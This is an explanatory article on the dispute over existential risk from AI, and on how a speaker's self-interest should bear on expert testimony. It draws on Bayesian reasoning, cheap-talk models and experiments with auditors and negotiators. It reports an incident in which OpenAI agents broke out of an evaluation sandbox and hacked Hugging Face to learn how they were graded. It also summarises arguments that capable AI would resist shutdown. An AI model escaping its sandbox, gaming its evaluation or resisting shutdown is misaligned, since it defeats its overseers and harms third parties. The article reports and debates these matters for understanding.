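# Self-interest and expert disagreement about existential risk from AI

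## The dispute and the accusation of self-interest

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Some of the people who know the technology best, the concerned experts, think this risk is large enough to call for serious action now. Others, the sceptics, think it is negligible, too speculative to act on, or a distraction. Both camps include leading AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio are concerned experts, but Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI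 wiping out humanity.

The dispute reached the wider public in two steps. In May 2023, the press heavily covered the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned with a public post that accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. The post drew 150 million views, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios listed this figure alongside those of other well-known people in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

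AI researchers call such a number a p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. These numbers are hard to compare because people have different outcomes and time limits in mind. Hinton's 10–20% is for extinction. The 25% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios in 2025 is for things going "really, really badly", which may or may not mean that everyone dies. Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain and the online teaching company Coursera, gave a far lower estimate. In a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, which Constantin recounts, he put the odds of extinction from AI at roughly one in 10 million over a century. Hubinger's figure is more than a million times Ng's, for a period a tenth as long. Loose definitions cannot explain a gap that large, so the two men disagree about what is likely to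 happen.

### The case for concern

The core argument for existential risk from AI predates current AI systems. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a compact version. Russell argues that engineers give an AI system an objective and the system finds ways to achieve it, but nobody can write down everything that people care about, so the objective always leaves something out. The damage is limited when the system is weak, as with Russell's example of a social-media algorithm that gets more clicks by manipulating what users prefer. A system more capable than people would pursue an equally faulty objective on a global scale, and people could not simply switch it off. Almost any objective is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has resources,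 so the system would have a reason to stay on even without a fear of death or a desire for power. Greater intelligence would not correct the objective either. Russell notes that a self-driving car that gets better at driving does not start to refuse addresses divisible by 17. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general principle the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

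The argument concludes that if developers build systems more capable than people, and build them using this method, people will probably lose control of them. The argument includes no date or probability, which is one reason people who accept every step can still report very different p(doom)s.

### The sceptics' grounds

Sceptics raise several independent objections to the argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they class it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but which people still used and governed as tools. LeCun thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, is not close and that today's methods will not produce it. According to 박's Korean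 report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that outside mathematics and software, current AI does little more than replay knowledge people have already accumulated. He added that progress comes gradually and field by field, so no all-powerful system could appear overnight. Ng used to make a similar point by comparing the worry to one about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that if astronomers found an asteroid due to strike in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start on a problem also depends on how long the solution takes.

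A different complaint is that nobody can test the scenarios. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, points out that no empirical method exists for calculating the probability of extinction from an intelligence that does not yet exist. Researchers who take the danger seriously offer some support for this complaint. *Reframing AI loss of control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which has a contributor from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, found that even writers who discuss "loss of control" at length seldom establish what control is or what people would lose. But if nobody can calculate the probability of extinction, low estimates such as one in 10 million have no empirical basis either.

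Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the fullest case for the remaining ground, that present harms matter more, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, their reply to the 2023 statement. They grant that extinction by a superintelligent system (one better than people at almost any cognitive task) is "not an impossibility". But they argue that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, so a system that killed them would destroy itself unless machines already ran everything from mining to chip-making. Such an economy would take a long time to build, and at each stage people could notice the danger and step in. They add that governments and researchers have limited attention, and that surveillance, disinformation and military misuse of AI are already here. The argument is weakest on manipulation, since a sufficiently clever system might persuade people to build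 that economy for it. Their main reply is that society should work on today's scams and falsehoods, which may be sensible but does not show that people would notice the danger and step in.

### Where they stand in late 2026

Both camps now argue over an incident from July 2026. During an evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They did it to find out how they were being graded.

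Hinton treats the incident as a warning. In a Channel 4 News interview, reported in Bulgarian by 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, he compared it to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and said that AI's Chernobyl was still to come. His reasoning is close to Russell's. Even with no bad actor involved, he says, AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he added that humanity would be "toast" unless developers make AI systems that care about people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, Bengio said that the agents' actions would be crimes if a human had committed them, and that the companies admit to catastrophic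 risks yet "offer no convincing technical solutions". Russell has not softened his position either. He and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, have compared the risk from superintelligent AI to nuclear war, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026).

LeCun, who has left his post as chief AI scientist at Meta and now runs his own company, AMI Labs, draws the opposite lesson from the same facts. He told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the isolated test environments, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". Ng agrees that these are engineering problems. In October he told an audience in New Delhi that nobody controls an aeroplane perfectly, but that decades of finding and fixing faults have made flying fairly safe, and that AI is in the middle of that process. A month earlier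 he had called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", and Constantin observes that his wording has barely changed since 2023.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revise part of their position. They still regard the Hugging Face attack as primarily a security failure that known methods would have prevented. They still reject the assumption that an agent outside its makers' control is inherently catastrophic, and would rather see money go to defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered disease. But they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now see an urgent need for technical and policy measures against loss of control. The word "sceptic" fits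 them less well than it fits LeCun or Ng, because they doubt the story about superintelligence but no longer doubt that control is an unsolved problem.

Nobody in this group disputes what happened in July, but they disagree about what it means for the future. The incident alone is not enough to settle the disagreement, because LeCun's diagnosis and Hinton's are compatible. Better sandboxes might have stopped these agents, but the same kind of sandbox might still fail against much more capable agents.

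### The charge of self-interest

The facts have not settled the dispute, and each camp attributes the other's refusal to give way to a conflict of interest. Sceptics are accused of protecting their field and their income. Russell put denial among AI researchers down to "tribalism", an instinct to defend AI against perceived attack, and Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* remarks that LeCun also competes with the companies he criticises. On the other side, Ng says that businesses stoke fear for publicity, to convince investors that their technology is powerful, and to obtain rules that shut out cheaper rivals. LeCun says that AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause harm and how to prevent it, "usually have an agenda to push".

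The charge against sceptics is sharpest when it compares them with the fossil fuel industry. Engineers who made their living from oil disputed climate change, so perhaps researchers who make their living from AI dispute its dangers for the same reason. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* also compares the large technology firms with tobacco and oil companies, but it criticises the firms' talk of superintelligence rather than the sceptics.

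People who trade these charges usually run three questions together. The first is whether interest shapes what experts say. It could do so through dishonesty or through motivated reasoning, which is sincere reasoning pulled, usually without the person noticing, towards a conclusion they would like to be true. Jobs and opinions could also be linked without any distortion, if people choose jobs that fit the opinions they already hold. The second question is how far a listener should discount an expert's word on learning of the interest. A researcher with a large shareholding may be saying exactly what she would have said without it, in which case the discount should be small. The third is what a non-expert should believe after discounting. Most people cannot check the technical arguments and must rely to some extent on deference, which means adopting an expert's view because the expert holds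 it. Discounting one side's testimony does not settle how much they should trust the other's.

### Why a motive does not refute a claim

These questions are separate from whether AI threatens humanity. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from or what its author gains by it. Whether a future system would resist being switched off depends on how engineers build it, not on Anthropic's plans to list on the stock market or LeCun's stake in a rival approach.

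The fallacy is easy to see in this dispute because people on both sides have something to gain. If a motive for making a claim showed that the claim was false, the commercial interests of those who warn would prove that AI poses no existential risk, and the commercial interests of those who dismiss the warnings would prove that it does. These conclusions contradict each other, so a motive cannot show that a claim is false.

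Explaining where an idea came from also doesn't show that it is false. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry has imposed. This is doubtful, since Russell names Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener among those who raised concerns, long before there was an industry with AI models to sell. But even if Ball were right about the origin, the story could still be true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the technology executives who now call for a slowdown may be serving themselves, but also warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who is sceptical of the danger, also separates the claim from the person making it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) rejects Coxon's suggestion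 that humanity might be gone within five years, but defends Coxon against people who were spreading falsehoods about his career and politics.

Russell's own remark about tribalism is a milder case than it looks. It concerned a 2016 report in which a panel of AI researchers wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He first objected that the report gave no argument or evidence for this, and only then guessed at a motive. His guess does no harm because it explains an error he had already tried to establish on other grounds, but such a guess becomes a problem when it replaces the argument.

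How much an expert's motives matter depends on whether the expert gives an argument or only an estimate. Russell lays out the steps of his reasoning about subgoals, so a reader can check them for errors without knowing who pays him. But a listener who hears only a p(doom), whether Hubinger's 10% or Ng's one in 10 million, has to rely on the judgment of the person who gave it, so anything that might bias that judgment is relevant.

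## When a speaker's interest counts as evidence

In the 1940s the novelist and Christian apologist C. S. Lewis named a common form of the genetic fallacy "Bulverism". Lewis imagined a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sum. A Bulverist skips this check and tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons" (quoted in *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). According to FEE, a free-market think tank, Lewis's examples were Freudians, who attribute opinions to complexes, and Marxists, who attribute them to economic class. The Marxist example resembles the charge that AI researchers dismiss existential risk because of who pays them.

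Lewis's rule suits people who can check the claim themselves. A bank manager who has only a man's word for his balance would sensibly ask whether the man is applying for a loan. A listener who knows only a speaker's p(doom) is in the same position, and hearing the speaker's argument does not always help. The blog post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) describes a man who hears a good argument for a terrible conclusion, thinks "You can prove anything with arguments", and does not change his mind. This is reasonable if a false argument would have sounded just as convincing to him. He then has to ask how far he can trust the speaker.

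### Four ways that job and opinion come to go together

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) describes how a listener who believes a speaker is biased about a claim concludes that the speaker's report about it deserves less confidence. By bias Ballantyne means a tendency to form inaccurate or unreasonable views on a question, so a biased speaker can still be right on a given occasion. Bias is hard to establish, because a speaker can have an interest in a claim without being biased about it. Suppose that researchers at AI companies worried less about existential risk than equally qualified researchers elsewhere. At least four processes could produce that gap, and only one of them, motivated reasoning, is a bias in Ballantyne's sense.

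Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, illustrates **motivated reasoning** with a billionaire who sincerely believes that income tax is theft. The billionaire cannot simply decide to believe this. He looks for evidence on his own side, gives it more weight than it deserves, or reads unfavourable evidence as support, and ends up with arguments he expects an impartial person to accept. He doesn't notice he is doing this because it feels to him like following the evidence. If AI researchers reason like this, they will say the same things in private as in public, and their opinions will move towards their interests after they acquire them. Worsnip adds that a single convenient belief might be a coincidence, but a long run of them is much harder to explain without motivated reasoning.

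A researcher could also believe the risk is serious but say otherwise. Such **deliberate misstatement** is the only one of the four processes that predicts a gap between private and public views, so the evidence for it would come from anonymous surveys, internal documents and people who talk differently after leaving their jobs. A speaker can also mislead by withholding information. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides economists' models of communication into those where speakers can lie freely and those where they can withhold information but not lie. If outsiders know that a company ran a safety test, and the company usually publishes its good results, they can infer from its silence that this result may have been bad.

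**Selection effects** can make AI developers less worried than other experts without biasing anyone's judgment. People who find the danger implausible may be more willing to take a job building AI, and employers may prefer to hire them, so the difference in opinion exists before they start work. If the most worried employees then resign, the remaining staff will be less worried on average, although nobody has changed their mind. Ballantyne describes an attorney who finds expert witnesses for her side. Each witness may be honest and careful, but a jury learns little from the fact that she found some, since she would probably have found some even if her side were wrong. Selection therefore mainly weakens the evidence from how many experts hold a view, while a selected expert's reasons may be as good as anyone's.

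People who build AI may also be less worried because of **knowledge gained on the job**. Worsnip discusses an example from the philosopher Roger White, who knows David Hume's year of birth only because he studied philosophy. White's career explains his belief but gives nobody a reason to doubt it. Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences*, likewise argues that evidence of an irrelevant influence on a belief undermines it only sometimes. Knowledge gained on the job and motivated reasoning would both change people's opinions after they are hired, so comparing the same people before and after cannot separate the two. Studying outsiders with the same access and no stake, such as visiting auditors, would help. If insiders are calm because of what they have seen, the auditors should become calmer too. Insiders who know more should also make better predictions about the technology.

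A listener who learns only that an expert works for an AI company does not know which of these processes is at work, and several may well be. Knowledge is a reason to give the expert more weight than an outsider, while motivated reasoning and misstatement are reasons to give less. Philosophers also disagree about whether the convenience of a belief matters at all. Worsnip thinks that people who notice that a belief suits them should become less confident in it. His opponents reply that such people should keep the belief if the arguments support it. Even if that is right for the believer, it is little help to a listener who cannot assess the arguments.

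### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount once a listener has put numbers on how speakers behave. In odds form, the rule is:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the risk is serious divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the statement is if the risk is serious than if it is not. The numbers in this example are invented.

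Suppose the listener starts with a 20% probability that the risk is serious, which makes the odds 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An expert with nothing to gain either way dismisses the risk with probability 0.3 if it is serious and 0.8 if it is not. The likelihood ratio of a dismissal is therefore 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. A dismissal lowers the listener's odds to 0.25 × 0.375, or about 0.094, which is a probability of about 8.6%.

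Now suppose the expert owns shares that would fall if the public took the risk seriously. She dismisses the risk with probability 0.7 if it is serious and 0.9 if it is not. Her dismissal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 and lowers the listener's probability that the risk is serious only from 20% to about 16%. She warns with probability 0.3 if the risk is serious and 0.1 if it is not, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the listener's probability from 20% to about 43%.

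The same reasoning applies to a speaker who gains by warning, such as the founder of a charity that raises money to prevent AI catastrophes. Suppose he warns with probability 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.7 if it is not. His warning should raise a listener's estimate that the risk is serious from 20% to only about 24%, whereas an independent expert's warning would raise it to 47%. If he dismisses the risk, the estimate should fall from 20% to under 8%.

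| Speaker | Chance of dismissing a serious risk | Chance of dismissing a risk that is not serious | Listener's 20% after a dismissal | Listener's 20% after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 0.3 | 0.8 | 8.6% | 47% |
| Gains by dismissing | 0.7 | 0.9 | 16% | 43% |
| Gains by warning | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.7% | 24% |
| Dismisses whatever the facts | 1 | 1 | 20% | never warns |

### Why bias weakens testimony without reversing it

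The shareholder's dismissal is weak evidence that the risk is not serious. She is more likely to dismiss the risk when there is nothing to worry about (0.9) than when there is (0.7), so hearing her dismiss it should make a listener at least slightly less worried. Her motive to deny the danger does not make her denial evidence that the danger is real. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* similarly defines a partly reliable source as one that does better than a randomiser but worse than a truth-teller.

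A quantity from *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning about criminal evidence, shows what happens as the interest gets stronger. It is a kind of "lie factor", the probability that a witness reports evidence that does not exist, divided by the probability that she reports it when it does. To apply it here, suppose that the shareholder privately judges the risk exactly as the independent expert does and always says so when she thinks it is not serious. When she thinks it is serious, she dismisses it anyway with probability λ, which is then her lie factor. The likelihood ratio of her dismissal becomes:

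(0.3 + 0.7λ) / (0.8 + 0.2λ)

When λ is 0, she is as informative as the independent expert, and the ratio is 0.375. When λ is a little above one half, the numerator and denominator are roughly 0.7 and 0.9, as in the worked example. When λ is 1, she dismisses the risk whatever she thinks, so both are 1 and the listener's probability stays at 20%. Because the ratio rises towards 1 with λ but never exceeds it, a stronger interest can reduce the weight of her dismissal to nothing but can't turn it into evidence for the risk.

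Eliezer Yudkowsky, himself one of the best-known people warning about AI, argued in *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence* that bad reasoning does not reliably lead to false conclusions, so nobody can find the truth by negating what bad reasoners believe. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* quotes his example of when negating their beliefs could work. Embarrassing people who believe in flying saucers are evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults, because such believers would then be rarer if aliens existed.

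For AI, the equivalent condition is that dismissals are more common when the danger is real. This could happen if a company ignored the subject until its own tests alarmed it, and then paid experts to deny the problem. If it issued denials with probability 0.9 in the dangerous case and 0.6 in the safe one, a denial would raise the listener's probability of danger from 20% to about 27%. But besides having an interest in denial, the company has to know something that outsiders do not, and its denials have to be a response to that knowledge. Someone who accuses sceptics of denying a danger because it is real needs evidence of both the knowledge and the response, beyond the fact that the sceptics are paid.

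Weak evidence for a claim can also make people believe it less, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) attributes this to listeners' expectation that a speaker with a motive to persuade will offer the best evidence available. If that evidence is weak, they infer that there is probably nothing better. An AI company would invite this inference if it had all the test data on a product but defended its safety with a slogan. The inference is much weaker when a scientist says only two sentences on television, because an editor may have cut the rest.

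### What conflicting interests do to conversation

So far the listener has treated the speaker's habits as fixed, but a speaker who wants to persuade will adapt to how people listen. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard economic model of this situation. A sender knows a fact that a receiver doesn't, and sends the receiver a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender loses nothing by sending the message and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

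Suppose the severity of a risk lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. The listener wants to estimate it correctly, while the speaker wants the listener's estimate to be 0.1 too low. For each of them, the loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual estimate and the one they want. The speaker can say "minor" or "serious", and the listener at first takes these words to mean below and above 0.5, so he estimates 0.25 or 0.75. If the true severity is 0.55, the speaker wants an estimate of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so she says "minor". A listener who expects this will take "minor" to cover a wider range. They end up using "minor" for everything up to 0.7 and "serious" for everything above it, and the listener estimates 0.35 or 0.85. Adding more words would not help, because the speaker would misuse them.

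If the speaker wants the estimate to be at least 0.25 too low, she says "minor" at every level and the listener's estimate stays at 0.5. Hearing "minor" never raises the estimate above 0.5, so in this quite different model too, bias weakens testimony without reversing it. More generally, Crawford and Sobel show that the listener does better as the speaker's and listener's preferences become more similar, at least if they settle on the most informative equilibrium.

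According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people who want exactly the same thing can tell each other everything, while talk between people whose interests are completely opposed conveys nothing. Believing the opposite of whatever an outright opponent says wouldn't help a listener, because the opponent would notice and start saying the opposite too.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments in which people passed on less information as their interests diverged from the listener's, but often more than the theory's most informative equilibrium allows. A listener who discounted an interested expert as heavily as the theory recommends would therefore often ignore useful information. Experiments on professionals give a better idea of how large the discount should be than experiments on players in a communication game.

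*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) models senders who choose which pieces of their evidence to pass on. It proves that a receiver may do better with a sender who has seen only a few pieces but shares the receiver's preferences than with a well-informed expert who does not. This happens when extreme cases are fairly common, because an expert who knows a huge number of cases can always find a striking one that favors her side, and striking cases are a poor guide to typical ones. There are many striking anecdotes about AI, and people on either side can choose from them. An outsider who knows less than an AI company's staff, but has no preference about what the listener concludes, could therefore be the more useful source.

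### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that could harm the speaker's own interests. People tend to find such statements unusually convincing, and the worked example partly justifies this. The shareholder's warning raises the listener's estimate from 20% to 43%, while the charity founder's raises it only to 24%. In this example, speaking against her interest spares the shareholder the discount for self-interest, but it doesn't make her warning more convincing than an independent expert's, which raises the estimate to 47%.

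Whether a worry voiced against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight depends on how that interest affects what she says. If the shareholder hides her worries at random, about half the time, the ones she voices are no stronger than anyone else's. But if her interest makes her need stronger evidence before she speaks, she voices only her best-supported worries. In the cheap-talk example, the speaker says "serious" only when the truth is above 0.7, so the listener's estimate on hearing it is 0.85. It would have been 0.75 if a neutral speaker with the same two words to choose from had said it. Motivated reasoning probably also makes people need stronger evidence before they speak, since weak evidence is easier to explain away than strong evidence.

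Giving up money can make a speaker's message more informative, even where words alone would convey little. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) extends earlier work on speakers who can destroy some of their own money as part of their message. An AI researcher who gives up a well-paid job to warn the public does something similar. Her sacrifice is good evidence that she means what she says, but much weaker evidence that she is right. People also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, and employees who resign over a danger tend to be those who were most worried about it.

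A statement against interest loses its force if the speaker also gains from it in a way the listener does not see. When the head of an AI company says that AI might kill everyone, the warning seems to go against the company's interest, because it could frighten customers and bring in regulators. But if the company gains more than it loses, as Ng's complaint about investors and regulation implies, a listener who took the warning as a statement against interest would end up at 43% when he should be at 24%. The hidden gain can also be credibility. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* suggests that speakers sometimes pass over their strongest evidence because they want to look unbiased. An executive may likewise admit to a small danger so that people will trust a later denial of a large one.

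The listener may also not know whether the executive gains by dismissing the risk or by warning of it. Suppose he thinks the two are equally likely. Averaging the two rows of the table, she warns with probability 0.6 if the risk is serious and 0.4 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so her warning raises his probability that the risk is serious to about 27%. This is much closer to 24% than to 43% because people who gain by warning issue most of the warnings. Her warning should also raise his probability that she gains by warning from 50% to 84%. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* likewise models listeners who do not know a speaker's motives in advance as learning about the world and the speaker at the same time.

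A person's interests can favor some of their claims and not others. LeCun's company is betting on an alternative to today's dominant methods, so he benefits from saying that those methods will not lead to AGI. It is less clear that he benefits from saying that AI in general is safe, since fear of his competitors' systems might help him. A listener who discounts everything he says equally because he works in industry will misjudge at least one of these claims.

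Listeners' own preferences also affect how they judge other people's interests. Ballantyne reviews research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. In one experiment he describes, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed more self-interest to the US president than those who supported it. Introspection does not help much, because biased reasoning feels like good reasoning. Ballantyne compares the problem to that of a pilot at high altitude whose thinking may be failing for lack of oxygen. She needs an oxygen detector because she cannot find out by thinking harder.

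No such detector exists for bias, but Ballantyne and Worsnip each suggest a partial check. Ballantyne asks listeners to look for anything that might counteract the interest. His example is a father who prefers his son's performance at a music contest. A listener would normally discount this opinion, but has less reason to if the father is a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. Worsnip says that when opinion in a dispute lines up with interest, this is evidence of motivated reasoning on both sides. In the AI dispute, that means deciding how much to discount an opinion for a salary, a shareholding or a dependence on donors before learning whether the speaker warns of the danger or dismisses it.

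## Experiments and reviews on interest and expert judgment

The worked example used invented rates for how often people with a stake in the answer dismiss a risk. Nobody can measure the real rates for existential risk from AI, because nobody yet knows which experts are right. But researchers have measured how interest affects judgment in other fields, including lawsuits, accounting, drug trials and toxicology. In the laboratory, they can assign the interest at random, which rules out selection effects.

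### Taking a side before reading the evidence

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments that they and their coauthors based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, so the students' existing sympathies did not determine their roles. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each student privately predicted how much the judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, so nobody gained by misreporting a prediction. The pair then tried to negotiate a settlement, and both lost money if the talks dragged on. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did.

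The students' predictions and settlement rates depended heavily on when they learned their side. If they knew it before reading the testimony, the plaintiffs' predictions exceeded the defendants' by about $18,500 on average, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. If they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6% failed to settle. Both groups had the same stake when they made their predictions, so most of the bias must have come from reading with a stake in mind. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that people evaluate information selectively. For example, a plaintiff remembers the driver's speed, while a defendant remembers that the motorcyclist had no lights on.

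Few AI experts read the evidence before they take a side. Most AI researchers first look closely at the arguments for existential risk after they have chosen the field. AI safety researchers may have met the arguments earlier, but once they have changed careers because of them, they too have already taken a side when they read new evidence.

Telling the students about the bias did not reduce it, apparently because they expected it to affect their opponents and not themselves. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case did reduce it, and cut the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. One group of researchers ran these experiments, mostly with the same lawsuit. They also found the bias among experienced negotiators with real money at stake. In pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, each side tended to compare its district with others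 whose salaries suited its case.

### Auditors and hired valuers

Auditors have professional rules and a legal duty to be impartial, so they might resist the influence of self-interest better than students do. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 full-time auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether a company's proposed accounts complied with them. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The two groups' own valuations of the disputed items differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

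Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the auditors had only an imaginary client and no fee to lose. They also had reason to be careful. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which shut down after a court convicted it of obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". A real client would presumably influence auditors more, although they would also have to worry about lawsuits.

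In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues tested whether people who have taken a side can then judge impartially. In each experiment, 112 participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a company called E-Settle. After advising the buyer or seller, each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it came close to a valuation by eight professors of accounting and finance. The professors' figure was $14 million. In the first experiment, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. In the second, the gap was smaller, with averages of $16.5 million for the sellers' agents and $11.3 million for the buyers' agents.

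The agents had nothing to gain by distorting these private reports, so they probably believed what they wrote. They knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. In the first experiment, the buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the second, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process moral seduction, because professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

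Money mattered less than Moore and colleagues had expected. Some agents received a fixed fee, some received a payment that rose with their principal's success, and some hoped that their principal would reward them with future business. The gap between the two sides did not differ significantly between these pay schemes, so working for someone was enough to create it. However, the experimenters had only 56 agents across six groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

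If affiliation does matter more than money, a register of shareholdings would miss much of the bias in the AI dispute. A professor with no financial stake may still feel answerable to friends who build AI systems, and an AI safety researcher on a modest salary may feel answerable to colleagues who fear those systems.

### When the adviser declares the conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to make the expert declare it, so that listeners can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argued that a declaration can leave listeners worse off. Cain's dissertation of the same title details the experiment behind this claim. At Carnegie Mellon University, 147 students played either advisers or estimators. The estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for closer guesses. They saw each jar for only about ten seconds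 from a few feet away, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who had examined it closely.

Some advisers earned more when the estimator accurately guessed the value of the jars, which averaged $18.16, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of the second group, a bold note under their advice disclosed the conflict of interest to the estimator.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
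|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Estimators who saw the note disclosing the conflict of interest moved about $2.50 further from the advice than those who did not, though the difference was not statistically significant. But the advice they received was $4 higher, so they made larger errors than estimators who did not know about the conflict. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerate more after disclosure both because they expect the listener to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate, and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

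The coin jars were a flawed test because students tended to undervalue them, so an inflated suggestion was often closer to the truth. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Advisers who gained from high estimates suggested $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 when they had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting. This time the estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly more, but still too little. They earned $0.87 per house with disclosure and $1.37 without it.

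The house advisers mostly knew that they were misleading people. They earned a bonus for accurate private estimates, and these averaged between $200,000 and $204,000 in every condition, whatever the advisers told the estimators. But the E-Settle agents' private valuations moved a long way towards their own side. One possible explanation is that the house advisers had tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes, which left them little to reinterpret, whereas a whole company is harder to value. If so, interest should distort AI experts' sincere opinions about extinction more than their opinions about how an existing model performed in a test, because experts judging extinction risk have nothing like a comparable sale price to refer to.

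Listeners also have trouble ignoring a number once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was either 50% too high or 50% too low. Their answers shifted towards that figure. Warning some students that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low, made no significant difference. A p(doom) is also a single number, and listeners may find it just as hard to ignore after learning that the person who gave it stands to gain.

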